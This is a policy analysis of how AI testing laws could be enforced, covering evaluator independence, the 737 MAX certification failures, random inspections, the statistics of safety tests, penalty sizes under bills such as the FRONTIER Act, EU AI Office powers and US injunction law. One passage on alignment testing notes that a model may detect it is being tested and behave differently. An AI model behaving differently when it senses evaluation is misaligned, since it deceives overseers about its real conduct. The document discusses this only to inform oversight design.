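Developers might challenge a permanent government presence under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, but in 2015 it refused to treat hotels as one of them. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a developer take a disputed demand to a judge before complying, with a deadline of a day or two. The SAFE outline from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process," and a quick hearing would be consistent with both.

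Anthropic has started something similar voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" and that he wants legislation to include them. Such evaluators can notice things that a scheduled assessment would miss, such as an abandoned test or an argument among engineers about whether a result was real. In the invented case, an embedded evaluator might have heard about the 12 answers on the day the biologists got them.

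A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access can limit or withdraw it, and can control what they tell other people. For example, if an embedded evaluator finds that a developer's public risk report understates a danger, the developer could redact the evidence on the grounds that it would help competitors.

The redactions might be justified, but outsiders would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion. A court could not base a finding on evidence it had not seen. If an IVO had written the assessment, the July bill would let officials demand the full version and a judge read it under seal.

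Evaluators embedded by law could combine this kind of access with a duty to report to the regulator. Employees might say less in front of them, so the regulator would miss some information. It would still learn more than from an arrangement the company could cancel after the first bad report.

### Evaluator shopping

A developer that can choose its assessor will tend to choose one that gives favorable reports, a practice known as evaluator shopping. This can happen without bribery. If one IVO needs six weeks for its biology tests and another needs two, a developer in a hurry will hire the faster one, and the slower one will then have a reason to shorten its tests.

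The pressure would be unusually strong in this market because an IVO with two clients could lose half its revenue by annoying one of them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch to whichever agency was most generous.

Under random assignment, the regulator picks the assessor by lottery from those that are qualified and have no conflict of interest. Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which pays every assessor at a standard rate. The two work best together, because an assessor chosen by lottery but paid by the developer may still want to stay on good terms with it, and pooled funding does little if the developer can choose a friendly assessor.

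The best evidence on making audits reliable comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of them. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show the effect of random assignment alone.

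Smoke is much easier to measure than whether a model is dangerous, so rechecking would catch fewer mistakes in AI testing. Few assessors would be available, and a new one needs months to learn how a company works, so assigning assessors by lottery for three years would probably be better than drawing a new one for every report.

The July bill includes neither remedy, but it lets the Under Secretary require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report to validate earlier findings. That wording seems to allow the use of a different IVO from the one the developer chose. Using this power at random a few times a year would make lenient assessors worry more about losing their licences.

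### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of a regulator delegating too much. The FAA has long let people employed and paid by aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

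The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software. FAA flight test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

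The House transportation committee's 2020 report found a failure closer to the invented biology case. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

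Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and they have a right to talk to the agency directly. Manufacturers may not interfere with their work and must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Congress also limited the FAA's ability to delegate decisions about new safety-critical features before the agency has checked the assumptions behind them, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. It kept delegation because the FAA could not do all the work itself. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganized system was better but still left room for retaliation, for example through decisions about pay.

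An IVO is more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because its staff don't work for the developer. But it could easily lose track of a changing product in the same way. Suppose it assesses a model in January and the developer gives the model access to laboratory equipment in March. The July bill requires a new report within seven days if the IVO decides that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, but the IVO first has to hear about the change. Requiring the developer to tell its IVO about every significant change before making it, including changes to models used only inside the company, would solve this problem. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to question the IVO's work, which the FAA lacked for MCAS.

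### Inspections at random

A regulator can check on developers and assessors with unannounced inspections. Good evidence that these work comes from workplace safety in California, where state inspectors chose some workplaces at random. Agencies usually inspect after an accident, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year tends to improve anyway, so random selection makes it easier to tell whether the inspection itself helped.

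*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that had random inspections between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but had none. The inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. They had no detectable effect on employment, sales or company survival.

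Those inspectors could see a missing guard on a machine and order the employer to replace it, while an AI inspector may not recognize a fault. Researchers also could not repeat the study with only five developers and so few disasters. The result supports surprise inspections in general more than any particular design for AI.

With so few companies, the regulator should inspect all of them and randomize only the dates and subjects. On one visit, inspectors might compare a year of biology results with the developer's published reports. On another, they might check whether the safeguards on a live model match those the IVO tested. A developer that could not predict the subject would have to keep all its records in order. The inspectors could work on the company's own computers and take away only what they needed for the file.

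### How much a test can prove

Even honest tests with complete records leave a good deal of doubt. In the invented case, the model gave usable help on 12 of 200 questions, or 6 percent. If the questions were a fair sample of what users might ask, the true rate is probably between about 3 and 10 percent. Still, the result is strong evidence that the developer's claim that the model refused such questions was false.

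Even if the model had refused all 200 questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 1.5 percent, 10,000 similar requests would produce about 150 usable answers. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and real attackers would also try other kinds.

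A positive test result supports a legal finding better than a negative one. A test log can prove that a model gave dangerous help under stated conditions, but it can't prove that the model never will, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or stopped too early. Positive results are also open to some doubt, since an answer that satisfies an expert may not enable a novice to do the laboratory work. Asking novices to make a pathogen would be unethical, so researchers have to test this with harmless substitutes.

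Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from usual. If it does, a good result is poor evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. A bad result is still informative, because the model behaved badly even though it may have detected the test.

To assess a model's alignment, a regulator should give more weight to records of ordinary use, such as incident reports and logs of what the model did on the company's own systems. These records show how the model actually behaved, but only in situations that have already come up. For biological and cyber risks, deliberate tests are still necessary because waiting for real cases would be too dangerous.

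A finding should closely describe the test evidence, for example "This version gave usable help on 12 of 200 questions with its safeguards on." Another laboratory can check that statement and a judge can review it. The broader conclusion that "this model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm" also depends on assumptions about how many people would try to use that help, how skilled they are and what else could stop them. A regulator may have to reach that conclusion to justify a pause, but it should set out the assumptions separately so that a developer can challenge them without reopening the test.

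## Setting civil penalties large enough to deter

Suppose the regulator can prove that the developer in the invented biology case knew its public report was false. The July FRONTIER Act allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. If the false report stayed on the developer's website for 90 days, the government would seek up to $90 million. The developer's lawyers would reply that it made the statement once, on the day of release, and owes at most $1 million. The U.S. House text doesn't settle this, but an added sentence could provide that a false statement continues until the developer corrects it.

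### The amounts in the bills and laws

The last column of this table shows the penalty for a single 30-day violation by a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue. It leaves out the higher penalties for defying an emergency order. The last two rows show what two existing US safety regulators could charge in 2025. One of them, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), enforces workplace safety law.

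| Law, proposal or regulator | Maximum civil penalty, unless marked as a minimum | One 30-day violation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order | $30 million |
| Lieu-Moran AI Kill Switch Act (July) | $2 million per day; $20 million per day for defying a shutdown order | $60 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Minimum of $1 million per day, no stated maximum | At least $30 million |
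| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (July) | Minimum of $100,000 per day while the model stays available | At least $3 million |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2 draft) | Civil penalties, amount unconfirmed | — |
| MONITOR Act; revised FRONTIER Act | Unconfirmed | — |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
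| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | — |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $372,000 per violation per day | About $11 million |
| OSHA | $165,514 per wilful or repeated violation | $165,514 |

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) lists the Lieu-Moran penalty amounts. Warner's bill has the lowest daily penalty, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates that bill to July 21. In California, the attorney general enforces the state's limit, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

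The federal FRONTIER bill and California's SB 53 both use a $1 million penalty figure, but only FRONTIER multiplies it by the number of days. The Future of Privacy Forum had already noted that the June draft's penalty structure differed from those in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate is unusual because it sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. A developer that hands over a requested file one day late would owe at least $1 million, the same minimum as a developer that sells an untested model for a day. The bill gives judges no guidance on how far above the minimum to go in the second case.

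Some of FRONTIER's smaller penalties are hard to explain. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI, yet a large developer that operates a frontier model without registering owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The bill also forbids an IVO to lie in its reports but sets no fine for it. An IVO that lied would risk its licence, and its staff might face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements.

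### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. To deter it, the chance of a penalty times the size of the penalty must at least equal the gain:

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*, or *F* ≥ *G* / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

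Suppose a developer could earn an extra $600 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model 30 days early. If the government were certain to catch and fine it, the fine would have to reach $600 million, or $20 million a day, to deter it. If the government had only a 50 percent chance of catching it, the fine would have to reach $1.2 billion, or $40 million a day. FRONTIER's maximum fine for one violation over those 30 days is $30 million, or 5 percent of the gain.

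The Attorney General could try to charge several violations at once, since a developer that skipped a test might also have departed from its safety framework and published an incomplete report. But even if detection were certain, the government would need 20 separate violations on each of the 30 days to reach $600 million.

The real gap is probably wider, because *p* also depends on the government winning its case, and judges rarely impose the maximum. Suppose the government has a 50 percent chance of detecting the violation and an 80 percent chance of winning, and the judge then imposes half the maximum. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of the maximum, so the law would need a maximum of $3 billion, or $100 million a day.

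A month's sales may also understate the gain from releasing early. A developer that releases first can win customers who stay and attract investors at a higher valuation. If the early release increased the value of a $500 billion company by 1 percent, its owners would gain $5 billion. Some founders also want to build the most powerful AI first, and it is hard to say what fine would deter them.

However, a fine does not have to cancel out the whole gain by itself, because a violator may also lose customers, face private lawsuits and have to withdraw the model under an injunction. But in the example, these other costs would have to add at least $570 million to FRONTIER's $30 million fine to cancel out the gain, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

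Better detection can partly substitute for a larger fine. If the chance of a penalty rose from 50 to 90 percent, the necessary fine would fall from $40 million a day to about $22 million. If the chance fell to 10 percent, the fine would have to be $200 million a day. Discouraging informants therefore raises the necessary fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An employee is often the only person outside management who knows that the company skipped a test, so a whistleblower channel might deter more violations than doubling the fine would.

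Fines may also be too small to enforce emergency orders. If a paused model earns its developer $20 million a day in profit, FRONTIER's $10 million daily fine would leave the company $10 million better off for every day it ignored the order. Lieu and Moran's $20 million daily fine would only cancel the gain. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of prison and of a court order that FRONTIER requires the judge to grant.

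### Fixed, daily and revenue-linked fines

A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That is 7.3 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 0.73 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company could treat the penalty as a modest business expense, and it probably also gains more from releasing a model early.

Fixed amounts can also be too large for small companies. A company in FRONTIER's lowest tier with $50 million in revenue could be fined a full year's revenue for one report filed 50 days late. The Lieu-Moran bill generally covers only companies that make at least $500 million a year from their most advanced systems. Still, a year of violations at $2 million a day would cost $730 million, more than the smallest of those companies takes in.

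The European Union links its maximum penalty to revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, about four times FRONTIER's maximum for a single year-long violation. For a company with $5 billion, it is $150 million, less than half of FRONTIER's. The two maximums are equal at about $12 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so for a 30-day violation it exceeds FRONTIER's for any company with more than $1 billion in revenue.

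Revenue is a rough measure of how much a company gains from a violation. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so a 3 percent fine would be about $12 billion. A company that sells only AI might gain just as much from an early release but face a fine a tenth as large. The hypothetical research lab has no product and so no revenue, which means its fine would be zero. The EU's alternative of €15 million would cover the lab, but that is about 1 percent of the $1.5 billion it spends on AI each year. A better base would be the larger of a company's revenue and its AI spending.

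Congress could also link the fine to the company's gain. Federal criminal law already does this by letting a court fine a convicted company up to twice what it gained or twice what its victims lost. In the invented case, twice the gain is $1.2 billion, the amount needed to deter when the chance of detection is 50 percent. But the two sides would argue at length about how much money an early release had made. A workable maximum would be the highest of a fixed sum per day, a percentage of revenue or AI spending, and twice the gain where the government can prove it.

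Daily fines suit duties that a developer keeps failing to perform. A company that hasn't hired its auditor saves up to $1 million in fines for each day sooner it does so. Daily fines work badly for acts that a developer commits once and can't undo. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights without the required report, then posts the report the next day. The violation lasted one day, so the company owes at most $1 million under FRONTIER, although anyone who copied the weights still has them. The law should set a separate maximum fine for irreversible acts that doesn't depend on how long the violation lasted.

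Judges also need guidance on when to impose a high maximum penalty. The July FRONTIER Act gives judges no criteria for choosing an amount between zero and $1 million. California's law ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The Clean Water Act requires judges to consider how serious the violation was, what the company gained, its past record, its efforts to comply and what it can afford to pay. Congress could copy that list into an AI law almost unchanged.

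Very large civil fines are possible in the United States. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. Its share price rose when the press reported the amount, which suggests that a company can pay 9 percent of its revenue without much lasting harm. The rise does not prove that the fine was too small, because investors had expected about that amount and may have been relieved to see the matter end.

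### Repeat violations and self-reporting

Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with both global annual revenue and repeated violations. New York's law triples the maximum penalty after the first violation. OSHA's maximum for a repeated violation is ten times its maximum for a first serious one.

Raising fines for repeat violations makes sense when a first violation may be an honest mistake and a second suggests that the company isn't trying to comply. But it does little to deter a developer that needs to break the rule only once, for example because one early release would win the market. The first fine therefore has to be large enough to deter deliberate violations, and the law should reserve any leniency for accidents.

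The July FRONTIER Act does not escalate fines, link them to revenue or reduce them for developers that report themselves. The last omission may be the easiest to fix. In the hypothetical case, a developer that stays quiet has a 50 percent chance of paying $1.2 billion, so its expected fine is $600 million. If the law halved the fine for developers that confess, this developer could pay $600 million for certain, and a company that dislikes risk would usually do so. The developer would still gain nothing by breaking the rule, and the government would learn about the danger sooner and spend less on the investigation.

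If the discount were much more than half, a company could profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. The US Environmental Protection Agency avoids this by discounting only the punitive part of the fine. It can waive that part entirely for a company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and quickly fixes it, but it can still collect whatever the company saved by not complying. Under the same approach, an AI company would have to give up the $600 million. The discount should also end once an investigation begins or an employee has gone to the regulator, since the company would then be confessing to something the government was about to find.

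### Personal and criminal liability

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who may know nothing about the violation. The executive who ordered the early release may already have collected a bonus for it. Personal liability penalizes the executive directly, and prison has the further advantage that the company can't take on the penalty for them.

The July FRONTIER Act imposes criminal liability only for violations of emergency orders. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms both the criminal liability and the separate civil maximum of $10 million a day. The order also binds outsiders who know about it and help the developer, so a cloud company that kept a paused model running could owe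 the civil penalty too. A company's criminal fine could probably exceed $1 million, because the general rule allowing fines of up to twice the gain would also apply.

Before an emergency, the bill penalises developers but not the people who run them. The bill requires auditors and IVOs to sign their reports but requires no similar signature from anyone at the developer. Anthropic's framework would require each company to name the officer mainly accountable for its safety framework and to certify every year that it had complied, with civil penalties for a material misrepresentation. US company law is much harsher. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the act was wilful.

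Signatures make it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance of a result like the one in the biology case. If the law required the signer to ask for every adverse result before signing, the government could prove either that the signer knew or that the signer hadn't asked.

Prosecutors often charge someone less senior, however. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and victims' families. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An AI law with criminal penalties for ordinary reporting mistakes might mainly frighten the safety staff who write the reports, the people the regulator most needs to stay in their jobs.

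It seems reasonable to reserve prison for deliberately lying to the government or deliberately defying a pause. For less serious misconduct, a court could take back the bonus an executive earned from the release, or ban them from running a frontier developer for some years. Such a ban would be a severe punishment because the industry is so small.

### When the damage is larger than the company

No fine can make a company pay more than it has. The model in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 100,000 people and do $1 trillion of damage, so the expected loss to society is $10 billion. But a developer would be bankrupt after losing all $50 billion of its assets, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $500 million.

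A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk of a catastrophe would be a bad investment for the company, even though it would benefit society far more than it cost. Raising the fine for causing a catastrophe from $50 billion to $1 trillion would not change this, because the company has at most $50 billion to lose. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof." The problem is worse for the largest risks, which are the reason for having a testing law.

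The solution is to penalize earlier and smaller acts. A developer that skips a test gains perhaps $600 million, and a company with $50 billion can pay twice that amount. Unlike the damage from an attack, this gain is limited, so the deterrence condition can hold. This is a strong argument for fining missed tests and false reports heavily even when nobody gets hurt. Most of the deterrence has to come from these penalties for procedural violations, even though they can seem petty next to the danger.

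Compulsory insurance can help a little. US law requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, which together make about $16 billion available. Insurers also have their own reasons to inspect customers and charge careless ones more. But $16 billion is under 2 percent of the damage in the example, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so the government needs the power to stop the model in the worst cases.

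### Fines that discourage testing

Heavy fines can also make developers less willing to look for danger. An optional biology test might cost $1 million and have a 10 percent chance of revealing a problem that would take 30 days to fix. If a month's delay costs the developer $600 million, the expected cost of running the test is $61 million. If the developer skips the test, it can release on time and truthfully report that it knows of no problem.

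A ban on knowing falsehoods increases this temptation, because a company can't knowingly misstate a result it doesn't have. Larger fines give companies more reason to avoid learning about bad results. Lawyers would advise engineers to discuss doubtful results by phone, so nobody would write the kind of email that could have proved the biology case.

One advantage of FRONTIER's lack of a penalty for failing its safety standard is that a developer that tests thoroughly and honestly reports an alarming result doesn't owe a fine for that result. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would allow fines for deploying a model with "inadequately mitigated risks." Those fines would surely be aimed at the right target, the danger itself, but a developer could owe one because of its own candid risk assessment.

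Congress can reduce the conflict by making the important tests compulsory and setting the fine for skipping one well above the cost of a delay. In the example, a $100 million fine would make the $61 million test worthwhile if the fine were certain to be imposed. Developers should not be fined for honestly reporting a bad result or for delaying a release to fix the problem. The heaviest fines would then fall on companies that hid a bad result or released the model despite it. This doesn't help with dangers that the required tests don't cover, which the regulator would still depend on developers to investigate voluntarily.

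### Evidence that enforcement deters

No government has yet fined enough frontier developers to show whether fines deter them, so the evidence comes from other industries. The most useful is a study of publicity. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties, usually those above $40,000 or a similar regional cutoff. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared how neighboring workplaces behaved after penalties just above the cutoff and after penalties just below it. The penalized workplaces in both groups had broken the law to much the same degree, so any difference in their neighbors' behavior was probably due to the press releases.

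After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Employers seem to have worried partly about how their own workers would react to similar news. That fear could be strong at AI companies, whose researchers can easily find other jobs and often care about safety.

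Fines also deter companies other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward's study of water pollution from US pulp and paper mills, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's tougher reputation, and non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. If this holds for AI, the effect of a regulator's first case on other developers will matter far more than the amount it collects, and a weak settlement in that case would reduce deterrence across the industry.

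The evidence on large employers is less encouraging. *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates* (Haviland, Burns et al., 2012) found that inspections of Pennsylvania factories reduced injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year over the next two years if they led to penalties, while inspections without penalties had no such effect. But it found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and every leading AI developer is far larger than that. The reason may be that OSHA's fines are trivial to a large company.

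A small fine can even increase violations. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about being late until they could pay for it. Companies differ from parents, but a safety team may find it harder to delay a release once the finance department can compare a $1 million fine with a delay that costs $20 million a day.

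All these studies covered many similar workplaces or families, and most of the violations were easy to recognize. There are only a few frontier developers, and they already watch each other closely. A press release about one would reach the rest within minutes, so publicity might work faster than it did for OSHA. It might also backfire, since news that a model is alarmingly good at hacking could attract customers who want a powerful model. Researchers would struggle to tell which effect was stronger, because every company they could use as a comparison would have read the same news.

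## Choosing between agency orders and court orders

Congress has to decide who can compel a developer to stop breaking a testing rule. It could let the regulator issue a binding order, which the developer can then appeal. Or it could require the government to sue, so that no order binds the developer until a judge rules. The European Union uses agency orders for general-purpose AI models. US states use lawsuits, as does the July FRONTIER Act, except for emergency pauses.

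Suppose a law requires a biology evaluation before release, and a developer starts selling a model on March 1 without doing one. The model brings in $20 million a day. The dates in this table are assumptions, but the 30 days for the judge match the time the D.C. Circuit took to issue its first ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

| Stage | Agency order | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator asks for the evaluation | March 8 | March 8 |
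| Developer admits there isn't one | March 22 | March 22 |
| Government sets out its case | April 5, in preliminary findings | April 19, in a complaint to a court |
| First binding decision | April 26, by the agency | May 19, by a judge |
| Developer's sales by then | $1.12 billion | $1.58 billion |

The lawsuit takes 23 days longer, which is worth $460 million in sales to the developer. The difference becomes much larger if the judge refuses to act before the trial, because federal civil cases that reach trial commonly take two or three years, and the model would stay on sale throughout. Under an agency order, by contrast, the developer must keep the model off sale during its appeal unless a court grants a stay, which suspends the order.

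The speed of an agency order is a disadvantage when the agency is wrong. If the developer had run the evaluation but the agency mistakenly judged it inadequate, the order would cost the developer $20 million a day until a court corrected the mistake.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as a series of increasingly severe steps. The office can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model with the help of independent experts and require access to it, including its source code. It can then tell the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The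 Commission can also fine the provider without going to court.

In the invented case, the office would probably know about the model before its release. According to the European Commission, a provider that knows it is building a model in the most advanced class must tell the Commission, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The office would ask for the evaluation and find that none existed. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond.

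The developer could appeal to the EU's General Court and then, on questions of law, to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They are more cautious when reviewing the Commission's complex technical judgments and mostly look for clear errors. Filing an appeal does not suspend the Commission's decision.

The Commission has often been slow to use similar powers. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. It began investigating Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined Google in 2017. Google lost its final appeal in 2024. By comparison, the US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won a ruling less than four years later that the company had broken the law. A missing evaluation is far easier to prove than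 a monopoly, but these cases suggest that an agency with the power to decide will not necessarily decide quickly.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not sufficient. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

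The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it also lets a developer avoid a formal request by cooperating in private, where outsiders can't tell how much it disclosed.

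In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the Commission whether the AI Act allowed it to respond. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The only formal steps publicly known so far are requests for information, so nobody has seen how the Commission would deal with a provider that refused to withdraw a model.

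Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This protects other companies' secrets, but it would prevent the developer's own engineers, who are best able to find technical mistakes in the evidence, from checking it.

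Older models are another gap for now, because the Act gives providers a transitional period for models on the market before August 2, 2025, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The office is also understaffed. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Companies that build products on someone else's model may help, since they can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

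### State attorneys general

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. New York set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but the state's attorney general brings the lawsuits. Illinois legislators passed a similar law, SB 315, in May 2026, as the Washington Examiner reported.

California's attorney general would have some difficulty with the hypothetical case. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't prescribe a biology evaluation, so the state would have to show that the developer had promised one in its own framework. SB 53 also provides for a penalty but not an injunction. To take the model off the market, the attorney general would have to rely on another statute, such as California's unfair competition law.

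A dispute in February 2026 showed that a company's compliance with SB 53 can depend on how its framework is worded. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. The group could not take OpenAI to court itself because SB 53 leaves that decision to the attorney general.

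The July FRONTIER Act would also let participating state attorneys general sue under federal law. The US House text would require the state to notify the US Attorney General before filing, if feasible, and would let the US Attorney General join the case and appeal. A federal case over the same violations would suspend the state's case, which would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution.

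A US Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a case, settle it cheaply and probably end the state's case as well. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

### What a judge needs before ordering a company to stop

A US judge who finds a violation does not automatically issue an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court set out the usual test. The party asking for an injunction must show that:

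1. it has suffered irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not make good;
2. damages and other legal remedies are inadequate;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The test for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, is similar, but the party must also show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely if it has to wait.

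A judge can therefore let an unlawful activity continue. In the 1970s the US Navy dropped bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the water-pollution permit that federal law required. The trial judge ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) that the judge had been free to do so. In the biology case, a judge could likewise order the developer to run the missing evaluation while the model stayed on sale.

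The government would also struggle to prove irreparable harm, because the developer skipped the test that might have revealed it. A developer could therefore benefit in court from knowing less about its model.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a judge must order compliance with an emergency pause if the Attorney General shows that someone has violated it or is about to. The government doesn't have to prove irreparable harm or show that other remedies would be inadequate. Congress needs to be explicit when it waives these requirements. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the usual test for a preliminary injunction when the federal labor board requests one, because Congress had not clearly told them to do otherwise.

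For ordinary violations, the July bill only lets the Attorney General sue for "an injunction ensuring compliance", so a judge would probably apply the usual test to the biology case. Congress could extend the stricter rule to missing evaluations, since a judge can easily check whether one exists. Extending it to disputes over whether an evaluation was good enough would be riskier, because a judge might then have to shut down a widely used model over a technical disagreement without being allowed to consider the consequences.

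### Anthropic's lawsuit-only option

In its June framework, Anthropic offers court enforcement as one optional safeguard against an agency that oversteps. The agency could find a violation but would have to sue to obtain a remedy. It could ask the court for a fine, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. In the biology case, the ban might worry the developer more than the fine because it would delay the company's next release.

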